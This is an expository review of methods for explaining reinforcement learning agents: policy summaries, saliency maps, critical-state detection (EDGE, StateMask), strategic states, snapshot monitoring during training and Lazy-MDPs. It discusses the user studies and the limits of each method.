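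Matching helped people in one of the two tasks, and by much less than in the simulations. Even the HIV result may overstate the benefit, because Lage and colleagues chose test states on which a mismatch hurt the simulated viewers badly, with accuracy falling to 33% whichever way the mismatch ran. In addition, the imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the reward summary showed four sequences of three, which may have given people less variety to compare against.

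People also used features that the models did not include. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they were told in the instructions that it responds only to colour. Huang's simulations suggest that this kind of mismatch is harmful. Lage and colleagues conclude that summaries should adapt to the person, and suggest involving people in selecting the examples.

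### Correcting a viewer's expectations

Lee and colleagues have tried to adapt demonstrations to the viewer's current beliefs. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstration with versions in which the agent takes one wrong action and then behaves optimally again. Few people would imagine such routes. For example, no consistent penalty for mud would explain why a robot avoids the first patch and then drives through it on the way back. Their 2022 method instead samples reward weights that the viewer might believe in, works out which route each would lead the viewer to expect, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most remaining beliefs.

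This improved people's predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones. The researchers later suggested that the lessons had moved on from the early concepts too quickly. Their follow-up, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), therefore tests the viewer between demonstrations. After a wrong answer, the algorithm updates its estimate of what the viewer believes and gives the viewer the correct answer, another demonstration and more tests. In a user study, this reduced regret (the reward lost by a person's predicted route compared with the robot's best route) by 43% relative to a baseline. Practice and feedback may account for much of this gain, since they help learners in most subjects.

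An algorithm that can predict a viewer's mistaken expectation could also show the mistake and ask the viewer to correct it. Mathematics teachers have had some success with such *erroneous examples*, mostly in helping students remember the material later. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tests the idea on two simple robots. One delivers packages around mud and recharging stations, and the other can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. The errors are routes the robot would never choose, taken from the most common wrong answers in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. They differ from a highlight clip of Pac-Man being caught, which shows the agent's own failure.

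All 39 participants saw the same correct demonstrations and faced the same practice situations, but they practised in different ways:

- The control group predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group predicted the route and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

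Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned for another one to one and a half days later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions or regret on either test, or in how much they changed between tests (p = 0.59 for correct predictions and p = 0.23 for regret). They also did not differ in how much they felt they had learned or how taxing they found it. Narayan emphasises a trend in retention, in which the control group got slightly worse between the tests while the other two groups improved.

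That trend is weak evidence for showing mistakes. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group, which saw no erroneous examples. Everyone who did see them also had to write explanations, so even a reliable improvement in the erroneous-example group could come from the writing. Only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned, and dropout might also have affected the comparison. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates that it needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. For now there is no good evidence that erroneous examples add anything to correct demonstrations.

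The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs and only two mainly by imitation. The reward-based reasoners also generally predicted the robots better. Lage and colleagues found almost the reverse with HIV treatment, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. People naturally ask what a robot on a small grid is trying to reach or avoid, but the purpose of a drug decision is much harder to guess from six unfamiliar bars on a chart.

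### Combining several criteria

A summary can also draw on several criteria without modelling the viewer at all. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio look for moments that stand out statistically in an agent's history. Their aim is to convey how competent the agent is at each part of a task, more than what its goals are. The analysis uses counts of how often the agent visited each state, took each action there and moved on to each next state, along with its value estimates. From these it extracts four kinds of moment:

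- **Frequency:** the states the agent visited most and least often.
- **Certainty:** the states where its choice of action was most and least consistent, measured by the entropy of its past choices on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Value:** local maxima, where no possible next state has a higher value, and local minima, where none has a lower one.
- **Sequences:** the most likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum, which shows the agent getting out of difficulty.

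Sequeira and Gervasio tested these on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. They trained three agents. One was tuned to play well. Another could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The last received a huge penalty for dying in the river, so it never crossed. The study had 77 participants after exclusions. Each saw several of the 11 types of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side, and judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed.

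The table shows how far people's comparisons of the three agents diverged from the agents' actual results, which are the average level reached and the average number of lives lost. A 0 is a perfect match, and a 1 is the greatest possible divergence.

| Summary | Level it can reach | Help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
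| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips of frequent states gave people an excellent idea of how far the agents could get but a very poor idea of how much help the agents needed. Clips of infrequent states did the opposite, and combining the two worked well for both questions. Clips of states where the agent was certain also worked well for both, but they misled people about where the cautious agent spent its time and which parts of the game it needed to practise. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single technique gives a correct understanding of every agent in every situation.

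Using more criteria to choose clips did not help. The summary with one clip of every kind was longer than most of the others, yet its viewers made some of the worst judgements. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused people. Half of its clips also showed rare or uncertain moments, which may have made the agents look worse than they were.

No summary appeared to help people see where the agent that avoided water needed practice. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was that it did not jump onto the logs. But the study measured the need for practice by counting deaths in each part of the game, and this agent never died in the river because it never entered it. A viewer who correctly identified the river as the problem would therefore have scored badly.

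These agents observed only four simple features at a time, so counting visits to each state was easy. An agent that takes screen pixels as input may never encounter exactly the same state twice. *IxDRL* (2023), a later toolkit, extends the analysis of interestingness to deep reinforcement learning. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest telling viewers what each clip is meant to illustrate and giving them figures for the agent's overall performance, so that they do not mistake a rare failure for typical behavior.

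## Explaining one decision or one episode

A policy summary shows what an agent tends to do. Someone who has to accept, correct or debug a particular action also needs to know why the agent took it. If a self-driving car brakes on an empty road, an engineer has to find out whether it reacted to a shadow or had learned to brake there for some other reason, because the two faults need different repairs. The engineer may not be able to identify the fault from ten clips of the car braking elsewhere.

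*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which watching an agent play does not reveal how it chooses its moves. The researchers trained agents to copy a strong player's moves in three Atari games, and added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the strong player's most likely next move. Control agents learned the same task with random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen. All the agents reached human level or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Yet the agents trained with real hints could rely on them alone, and would presumably fail once the hints disappeared.

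Reward decomposition can explain why an agent chose an action, but only if developers build it in before training. To explain an agent that is already trained, researchers have to work from its inputs and outputs.

### Blurring one part of the screen at a time

Greydanus and colleagues look for faults like this with a *perturbation saliency map*, an overlay that marks how strongly each part of the screen affects the agent's output. For every frame, the procedure is:

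1. Run the network on the original frame and record its output.
2. Blur a small area around one point on the screen.
3. Run the network again on the blurred frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Measure how much the output changed.
5. Repeat this at points five pixels apart (256 points on their 80-by-80-pixel frames) and colour each area by its result.

The blurred frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

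where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and fades towards zero around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the picture stays sharp everywhere except near that point. If the point is on the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smudge and the network has less information about where it is.

The saliency of the point is

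S = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))²,

where z(a) and z′(a) are the network's raw scores for action a before and after the blurring, and the sum is over all actions. Suppose a Pong agent gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to moving up, moving down and staying still. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner changes only the first score, to 1.9, the saliency is 0.005. A second map applies the same measure to the agent's estimate of its future reward.

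A simpler way to remove information is to cover the area with a grey square, but the square adds edges and colours that can also change the output. Using the network's gradients instead is quick, but the tiny pixel changes involved may not correspond to any realistic image, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read.

The formula adds up squared differences, so the map shows that an area matters but not which action it favours. VisionMask, the method in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), addresses this by learning to produce a separate map for each action.

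### What the maps revealed

In all three games with hint pixels, the saliency maps differed clearly between the agents that could use the hints and the control agents. Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind. After watching the plain videos, 35% of the students correctly chose the control agent as having the more robust strategy, compared with 58% after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

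The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might come from watching twice. But most students had first said the cheating agent mainly used the ball, and on the second viewing 68% named the hint pixels. They are unlikely to have worked that out just from watching again.

The saliency maps also changed how the researchers explained one agent's play. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency map showed that, while lining up the shot, the agent responded almost only to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. They concluded that it had memorised a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent is completely predictable.

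The explanation is plausible, but the map does not establish it. The procedure blurs only the current frame, but these agents also remember earlier ones. An agent that can roughly predict the ball's path may respond little to a blurred ball, whether or not it has memorised a routine. Playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would be a better test.

### Testing the stories people tell about saliency maps

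*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers rarely run such tests. It collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims (87%) proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) had additional or more direct experimental support. Some were hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

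Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces a screen that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can move objects or edit the score and let the game draw the new screen.

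Their first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps. The researchers' tests suggest that the agent had learned, at most, something about tunnels in particular places. If it had learned to aim at tunnels wherever they appeared, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either.

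In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the display, randomising it, freezing it and making it count down. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed very close to the original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

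This result counts only partly against saliency maps. The map correctly identified the score as important, since tampering with the score affected the agent's play. But it didn't show how the agent used the score or how much a wrong score would harm its play.

The last claim was that Amidar enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers based this on watching the saliency maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not support it. Only one of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation in the expected direction (r = −0.28). When the researchers themselves moved enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

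Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and cannot explain behaviour on their own. Their tests cover two games and one type of agent, which had no memory, so they do not show that Greydanus and colleagues were wrong about their own agents. They do show that a convincing interpretation of a map can easily be false. The maps still show whether blurring an area changes the output, but only that. Interpretations become unreliable when a viewer adds a concept such as "aiming" or "avoiding", which the map does not measure.

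Saliency maps have had some success as a source of hypotheses. Greydanus and colleagues had a Ms. Pac-Man agent that played badly, and its maps suggested that it was following the changing appearance of the corridors and ignoring the ghosts. This led them to look at the rewards, where they found an explanation that anyone can check without trusting the maps: the agent received zero reward for being caught, so it had little direct reason to avoid capture.

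### Predicting the result of an episode

Even a correct saliency map explains only one moment. To show where a decision is likely to lead, *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) groups states and graphs how the agent moves between the groups.

A person may also want to know which moments in a particular game decided its result. To identify these moments, *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model on tens of thousands of the agent's finished episodes to predict the final reward from the states and actions. The model doesn't need access to the agent's network or value estimates.

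A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order, first summarises each time step and the episode as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then turns these summaries into one number f for each step. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes. Finally, a weighted sum predicts the reward:

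y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise.

The weights show which steps most influence the prediction. For games that end in a win or a loss, each outcome has its own set of weights, and the model converts the two sums into probabilities.

To train the model, Guo and colleagues maximise

E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

The first term is larger when the model gives high probability to the rewards that occurred. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's learned distribution q moves away from its starting assumptions p. Here u is a small set of reference values that makes the calculation manageable. An additional penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so fewer steps are marked as important.

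Although the method is meant to explain episodes, its basic version gives each time step the same weight in every episode. Step 120, for example, gets the same weight whatever is happening at the time. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the weights as a global explanation. To explain one episode, they suggest adding the steps in it that correlate most strongly with the heavily weighted ones. They also tried a variant in which a small neural network sets new weights for each episode, but report in the supplement to *EDGE* that it had slightly lower fidelity.

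The basic model predicted the winner of unseen episodes with at least 99% accuracy in all three main test games. This is only limited evidence that it found the steps that caused the result, because the end of an episode often shows who won. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Those steps predict a loss very well, but the mistake that caused it may have come earlier, when the paddle moved out of position.

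*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also starts from predicted returns, but uses only video. As Saulières describes it, one network predicts the agent's reward and another learns to mask out the frames unnecessary for that prediction. Saulières's own method, History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP), works for outcomes other than reward. The user specifies a condition that holds at the end of a sequence, such as the agent's failure, and HXP finds the actions that were most important in causing it.

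### A fidelity test for time steps

Guo and colleagues test whether the steps that a method selects really affected the result. They take the method's top-ranked steps in a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They then replay the episode up to the start of this run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and let it finish the game normally. In the version where higher is better, the score is

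log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / T),

where d is the change in the final reward, d_max is the largest change possible, l is the length of the run and T is the length of the episode. Suppose random actions over 10 steps of a 200-step game turn a win into a loss. The score is log(1) − log(0.05), or about 3.0. If it took 40 steps to do the same damage, the score would be only 1.6. (Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign, so lower scores are better in their paper.)

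In all three main games, EDGE identified the steps that matter to a reward prediction with higher fidelity than the other methods tested. The test is fairly crude because it ignores important steps outside the longest run, and Guo and colleagues suggest extending it to several runs.

They also ran a test whose results are easier to interpret. They used each explanation method to find the 30 time steps that were most often important in 2,000 games the agent won, then forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points with EDGE's steps and by 30 with those of the best alternative. EDGE's lead was much smaller in two games between simulated humanoid robots, and it wasn't statistically significant in either. The drops were 35 and 34 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker (p = 0.35),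 and 43 and 41 points in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout (p = 0.28).

### Learning where random actions do no harm

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) experiments on the running agent instead of predicting the result from recordings. It trains a second network, the mask, which receives each state and outputs 0 or 1. If the mask outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The mask is trained to find states where this replacement doesn't affect the return, and a state's importance is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there.

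In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random for a while after hitting the ball, because nothing it does will change the ball's path. It has to act properly again as the ball comes back.

The objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. A mask that never replaced an action would achieve this perfectly and explain nothing, so Cheng and colleagues also require a minimum rate of random actions. In practice they encourage this with a bonus proportional to the probability of replacing an action. They set the bonus to zero in five of their ten games, which left those masks with no explicit incentive to replace actions. In the two games where they varied the bonus, though, it had little effect on fidelity.

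Minimising the gap directly can make training unstable, because the masked agent's return may keep jumping between values below and above the original agent's. Cheng and colleagues therefore push the return upwards but limit how far it can rise. If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 6, any new return between 6 and 14 keeps the gap at 4 or less, so the upper limit is 2 × 10 − 6 = 14. They prove that the gap cannot grow if each update meets conditions of this kind. In their experiments, which used an approximation, the gap shrank steadily. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by reformulating the objective so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise it, with a bonus each time the mask replaces an action.

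Across the ten games, the masked agent's average return differed from the original's by a mean of 5.2%. The difference ranged from zero in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, to 15% in the card game DouDizhu. The masks therefore worked roughly as intended, though some of the actions replaced in DouDizhu evidently mattered.

StateMask also had the highest fidelity score in every game, whether the test used the top 10% of steps or up to the top 40%. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell when the researchers forced the agent to act at random in the 10% of steps each method ranked highest. "State value" ranks states by the return the agent expects from them. "Action gap" is essentially Huang and colleagues' score, the best action value minus the average action value.

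| Game | EDGE | State value | Action gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask comes first in every row, but its lead varies widely. It is far ahead in the board game Breakthrough and barely ahead of the action gap in Kick-And-Defend. In StarCraft II, results varied so much between the three runs that its lead is uncertain.

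Cheng and colleagues attribute ranking states by value to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both of those papers rank states by gaps between action values. The state-value column therefore does not show how StateMask compares with HIGHLIGHTS. High-value states also suit this test poorly because an agent that is about to win can often act at random and still win, which probably explains the tiny drop in Pong. The action gap is a fairer comparison, but some of the agents did not supply action values, so the researchers had to estimate them, and poor estimates would make the action gap look worse.

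The design of the tests also favours StateMask. It learns where random actions do harm, and the researchers then measure how much harm random actions do. The results are good evidence that it finds these points well, but people often want to know something else. For example, an engineer might want to know where a slightly better action would have won the game, and a mask trained on random actions may not show this.

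Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of good and bad decisions can cancel out. If the agent makes one excellent move and one terrible one, replacing both may leave the average return unchanged. The mask could then mark both as unimportant, even though a person would want to see them.

The selected steps can still correct a viewer's impression of a game. In one StarCraft II match, the agent built an army early and later destroyed the enemy base. StateMask ranked the early building decisions as important and the final assault, which a person might well have highlighted, as unimportant. By the time of the assault, the enemy had no army left, and the agent's units would have attacked the remaining buildings automatically.

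Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to watch videos of Kick-And-Defend and choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask for a strong agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. This is encouraging for usability, but agreement with intuition is not evidence that an explanation is true, since the Amidar enemies also matched people's intuition.

### Between one decision and the whole policy

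*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes SSX, a method that explains a policy by the intermediate goals the agent passes through on its way to the final goal. Its explanations can cover anything from the next few moves to an entire policy.

SSX first finds the most likely path from each state to every other state when the agent follows its policy. It then groups states that the agent moves between easily, and favours including a state in a group if many of the paths out of that group pass through the state. Finally, it picks a few *strategic states* in each group, choosing ones that lie on many of the outgoing paths and are not too close to each other.

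For example, in a grid of four rooms connected by doors, SSX recovers the four rooms almost exactly and identifies the doors as the strategic states. A person can then describe the policy as heading for the door that leads towards the goal. A decision tree for the same policy groups states by action, so it puts cells from several rooms together because the agent goes up in all of them. This makes it harder to see what the agent is trying to reach.

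Strategic states may not be important in the HIGHLIGHTS sense. If an agent walks past a door, it may lose only a step or two by turning back, so the difference in value between its best and worst actions there could be small. The door is still the most useful thing to mention when explaining where the agent is going.

The four-room grid is small enough for SSX to analyse completely, which makes the explanation global. In larger games, SSX considers only the states within a fixed number of moves from the current one. The researchers used six moves for a game in which the agent has to get through a door, and eight for a small version of Pac-Man. When the door was locked, the strategic states showed the agent looking for the key and then picking it up. When it was unlocked, they showed the agent turning to face the door and then going through. Increasing the number of moves widens the explanation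 gradually, with no natural point at which it stops being local.

The paper's user study tested whether people could identify an agent's overall goal from these local explanations. The researchers trained one Pac-Man agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. Each participant judged ten SSX explanations and ten from VIPER, a method that distils a policy into a decision tree. For each explanation, they chose which agent it described or answered "unclear". To make the comparison fairer, the researchers displayed VIPER's rules as pictures of the board.

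The analysis covered 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, after five likely duplicates were removed. Participants identified the agent correctly more often with SSX than with VIPER (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

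The result suggests that a few local explanations can convey an agent's overall aim. But participants chose between only two aims, which the researchers had made very different, and did not have to predict the agent's moves. The study also did not compare SSX with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which might have made it just as obvious whether Pac-Man was chasing food or the ghost.

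## Building the explanation into training

Highlight clips, saliency maps and StateMask all explain an agent that has already been trained. Some researchers argue that explanations should come from the learning process instead. Dao (2022), in *Snapshot-driven deep reinforcement learning*, objects that most methods assume the agent has finished learning. Such methods therefore cannot show how the agent's behaviour developed or help it learn better.

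Another advantage is that the agent can use the explanation too. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) builds a mask into the agent's network that highlights important objects on the screen, and follows it with a second module designed to help the agent learn. The mask is therefore part of the agent, whereas a perturbation saliency map probes a network from outside. The paper tests this design on 57 Atari games.

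*Why the Agent Made that Decision* lists the need to retrain an existing agent as a drawback of intrinsic methods. These methods also differ in how much the agent depends on what they display. In its original form, DRL-Monitor, one of the earlier methods, does not affect the agent at all.

### Recording moments during learning

Dao, Mishra and Lee, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, attach a second model to an agent while it learns. This monitor tries to reproduce the agent's action values from as few remembered examples, or *snapshots*, as possible. Its estimate for a state and action x is

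Q̂(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the snapshots, each w is a weight, and k measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Two examples are similar only if both their states and their actions are similar. The monitor compares states by the activity they produce in one of the network's later layers rather than by their pixels. If a position in Pong has a similarity of 0.9 to a snapshot with weight 2, and 0.2 to one with weight −1, the estimate is 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

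The monitor updates its collection repeatedly during training:

1. It fits the formula to recent experience together with the snapshots already in storage.
2. For each example, it calculates a quality factor q, which measures how much the example improves the fit, and a sparsity factor s, which measures how much it overlaps with the others. It keeps the example if q² > s and drops it otherwise.
3. It checks that its error is well below the error from always guessing the average value. If not, it discards the whole batch.
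4. It compares each remaining example with those in storage. If one of them has a similarity above 0.99, the monitor only updates that snapshot's weight. Otherwise it stores the new example.

Each stored snapshot consists of the original image, the action, and the mean and variance of its weight. The rule selects examples that are useful for estimating other values, which can include uneventful positions. HIGHLIGHTS instead selects moments when a mistake would have serious consequences.

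The selection rule comes from sparse Bayesian reinforcement learning (SBRL), an earlier method that needed a person to design the features describing each state. Mishra and colleagues extended it to images in 2018 with Visual-SBRL, which encodes each image as a list of features, applies the same kind of rule and stores the original images. The sparse model is the learner in Visual-SBRL, so the stored images help determine the values the agent acts on, whereas DRL-Monitor only imitates the values of a separate neural network, which can learn its own features.

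### What the snapshots show about learning

Dao and colleagues tested DRL-Monitor with Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. In Pong, it had stored 764 snapshots by the end of training, of which 221 were active, meaning that their weights were not close to zero. The snapshots with the largest weights changed as the agent improved:

- After 300,000 iterations, they showed moments that led directly to losing a point.
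- After 1.5 million, they showed the agent returning the ball, but only when it was already close.
- After 1.9 million, they also showed how to move while the ball was still far away.

Clips of the finished agent could not show the order in which it learned these skills, because by then it had all of them. If an agent stops improving, this order could help an engineer work out which skill is missing.

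Dao and colleagues trained an agent in a maze, always starting it from the top left corner. When they started the trained agent somewhere else, it took an unnecessarily long route, and the snapshots most similar to its position showed the wrong turns. Snapshots from that side of the maze had low weights because the agent had rarely explored there. This plausibly links a fault in the final policy to a gap in the agent's experience.

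The weights also depend on which past transitions the agent has stored. In the maze, snapshots with negative weights were active early in training, but only positive ones remained at the end. Dao and colleagues explain that by then most of the stored transitions came from successful play. The disappearance of the negative snapshots is therefore not evidence that the agent had stopped treating those moves as bad.

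Training on Ms. Pac-Man produced 993 snapshots, 236 of which were active at the end. Late in training, two of the three snapshots with the largest weights showed Pac-Man heading for food with a ghost nearby. Dao and colleagues conclude that the agent values food too highly, and call this the key reason it plays worse than people. They suggest that the stored transitions may have contained too few bad outcomes, but they did not test this by changing the mix. A simpler possibility is that the rewards themselves favored food, since the paper lists 10 points for each dot but no penalty for being caught.

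### Fewer snapshots, and a use for them

Several hundred snapshots are a lot for a person to study. *Learning Sparse Evidence-Driven Interpretation to Understand Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Dao, Huff and Lee, 2021) reduces the number in two ways. Its model estimates the value of each state instead of each action, so similar states no longer produce separate snapshots just because the agent acted differently in them. It also uses the network's gradients to mask parts of the image that had little influence on the chosen action, so the model treats two screens that differ only in those parts as the same.

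Dao reports that the first change left 357 snapshots in Pong and that masking reduced this to between 65 and 86. In Breakout, masking reduced the number from 414 to 124. The Pong counts are only loosely comparable with the original 764, which came from an agent trained with a different algorithm. The smaller collections reproduce the agent's values less accurately. In Breakout, the error rose from 0.0 without a mask to 1.82 with the strictest one, although the target was below 0.1.

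In the original DRL-Monitor, information flows only from the agent to the monitor, so the agent would learn the same policy without the snapshots. In *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*, Dao and Lee use the monitor to help choose the training data. Many agents learn from random samples of their replay buffer, but here the monitor tags the relevant transitions, and in the experiments half of every training batch came from the tagged ones. Dao reports an average improvement of 47% over ordinary sampling across 11 Atari games. The size of the gain is uncertain because most of the games had only one training run and the buffer was small.

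Developers who want such a record have to connect the monitor before training and choose its similarity measure and thresholds. They could fit a similar model after training, and the 2021 version can analyse a finished agent, but the result would describe only the final values. They can't recover the learning history unless someone saved copies of the agent and its experience during training. Retraining would produce the history of a new agent, which might learn things in a different order.

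### Making the agent pay to act

Another way to find important decisions is to penalize the agent for each decision it makes itself. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent one extra action, which hands the current step to a *default policy*. The default might act at random, follow a simple program or be an older agent. The agent receives a fixed penalty c whenever it chooses an ordinary action, but none when it defers. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn both when to act and what to do.

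The rule for when to act follows from comparing two values. Let

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

be the value of action a before subtracting the penalty for this step. V(s′) is the return the agent expects from the next state, including any penalties it will pay later. If the agent acts, the best it can get is max q(s, a) − c. If it defers, it gets the average of q(s, a) over the actions the default policy might take. It should therefore act only if

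max q(s, a) − average q(s, a) under the default > c.

Jacq and colleagues call the left-hand side the *lazy-gap*. Suppose the penalty for acting is 1 and deferring is worth 5. If the best action is worth 5.4, taking it would leave 5.4 − 1 = 4.4, so the agent defers and gives up 0.4 of ordinary return. If the best action is worth 9, taking it leaves 8, so the agent acts.

If the default policy chooses every action with equal probability, the lazy-gap has the same form as Huang and colleagues' score, the best action value minus the average, and the penalty acts as their threshold. The action values differ, however, because a lazy agent's values account for deferring again in later states and for the penalty whenever it does not defer. The penalty also changes which policy the agent learns, whereas Huang and colleagues apply their threshold to an already trained policy.

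The penalty is informative only within a certain range. The agent never defers if the penalty is too low and never acts if it is too high. Jacq and colleagues prove that the upper limit is the largest lazy-gap in any state when the default policy makes all later decisions. Developers can estimate this limit before training because they already have the default policy. The lower limit is harder to estimate because it depends on the best policy for the original task.

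### Where lazy agents take control

Jacq and colleagues first used small grids on which they could calculate the best policy. In one, the agent must cross three rivers by slippery bridges, with a penalty of 100 for falling in and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy was perfect on land but random on the bridges. As expected, the lazy-gap was positive only on the bridges. This result depends heavily on the default policy, since decisions on land look unimportant here only because the default already makes them well.

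In another grid, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. With a random default, a higher penalty made the agent act in fewer states, until it acted only to pass between rooms and near the treasure. Jacq and colleagues found that the lazy-gap singled out the key, the doors and the treasure. By comparison, the gap between the best and second-best actions was about the same all along the best path, and the gap between the best and worst actions mainly reflected how close the reward was.

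They then trained agents on Atari games, again with a random default. In Breakout, the agent took control just before it had to hit the ball. In Bowling, it took control to aim and deferred once the ball was rolling, when its actions no longer had an effect. In Ms. Pac-Man, it occasionally took control to escape ghosts, reach power pellets or collect several bonuses in a row. Jacq and colleagues inspected selected frames and found that the results matched their intuitions. This is encouraging, but they did not test whether seeing when an agent takes control helps anyone predict or correct its behavior.

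The experiments tested six penalties on six Atari games that are hard to explore, and compared the scores with those of a standard deep Q-network (DQN) to measure how much the penalties reduced the reward. The table gives some of the better results, averaged over three training runs.

| Game | Steps on which the agent acted | Score relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Under 10% | Almost 100% |
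| Zaxxon | Under 30% | 80% |
| Private Eye | 20% | Over 100% |

In Frostbite, agents trained with low penalties scored twice as much as the standard agent. They did so while acting at random most of the time, which can help an agent explore. When Jacq and colleagues put an apple worth a small reward in the key-and-treasure grid, ordinary Q-learning usually settled for the apple. The lazy agent kept exploring and eventually found the treasure when the penalty was 0.03, but it never took control when the penalty was 0.05.

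These scores show that a few decisions can account for most of a standard agent's performance in some games. They are weaker evidence about good play, because a standard DQN explores these games poorly and is an easy baseline.

Developers have to choose the default policy and the penalty before training, and both choices affect which states look important. The illustrations used penalties of 0.04 in Bowling, 0.1 in Breakout and 0.5 in Ms. Pac-Man, so a value that suits one game may be useless in another. Jacq and colleagues also note that their method does not answer "why" questions. It shows that a decision was worth the penalty, but a person still has to work out the reason.

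Studying an agent after training cannot show where it would have deferred to a default policy, because the agent never had that option. StateMask comes close by learning where random actions do no harm, but it does not change the agent's policy. A lazy agent, by contrast, learns a policy suited to letting the default make many of its moves.

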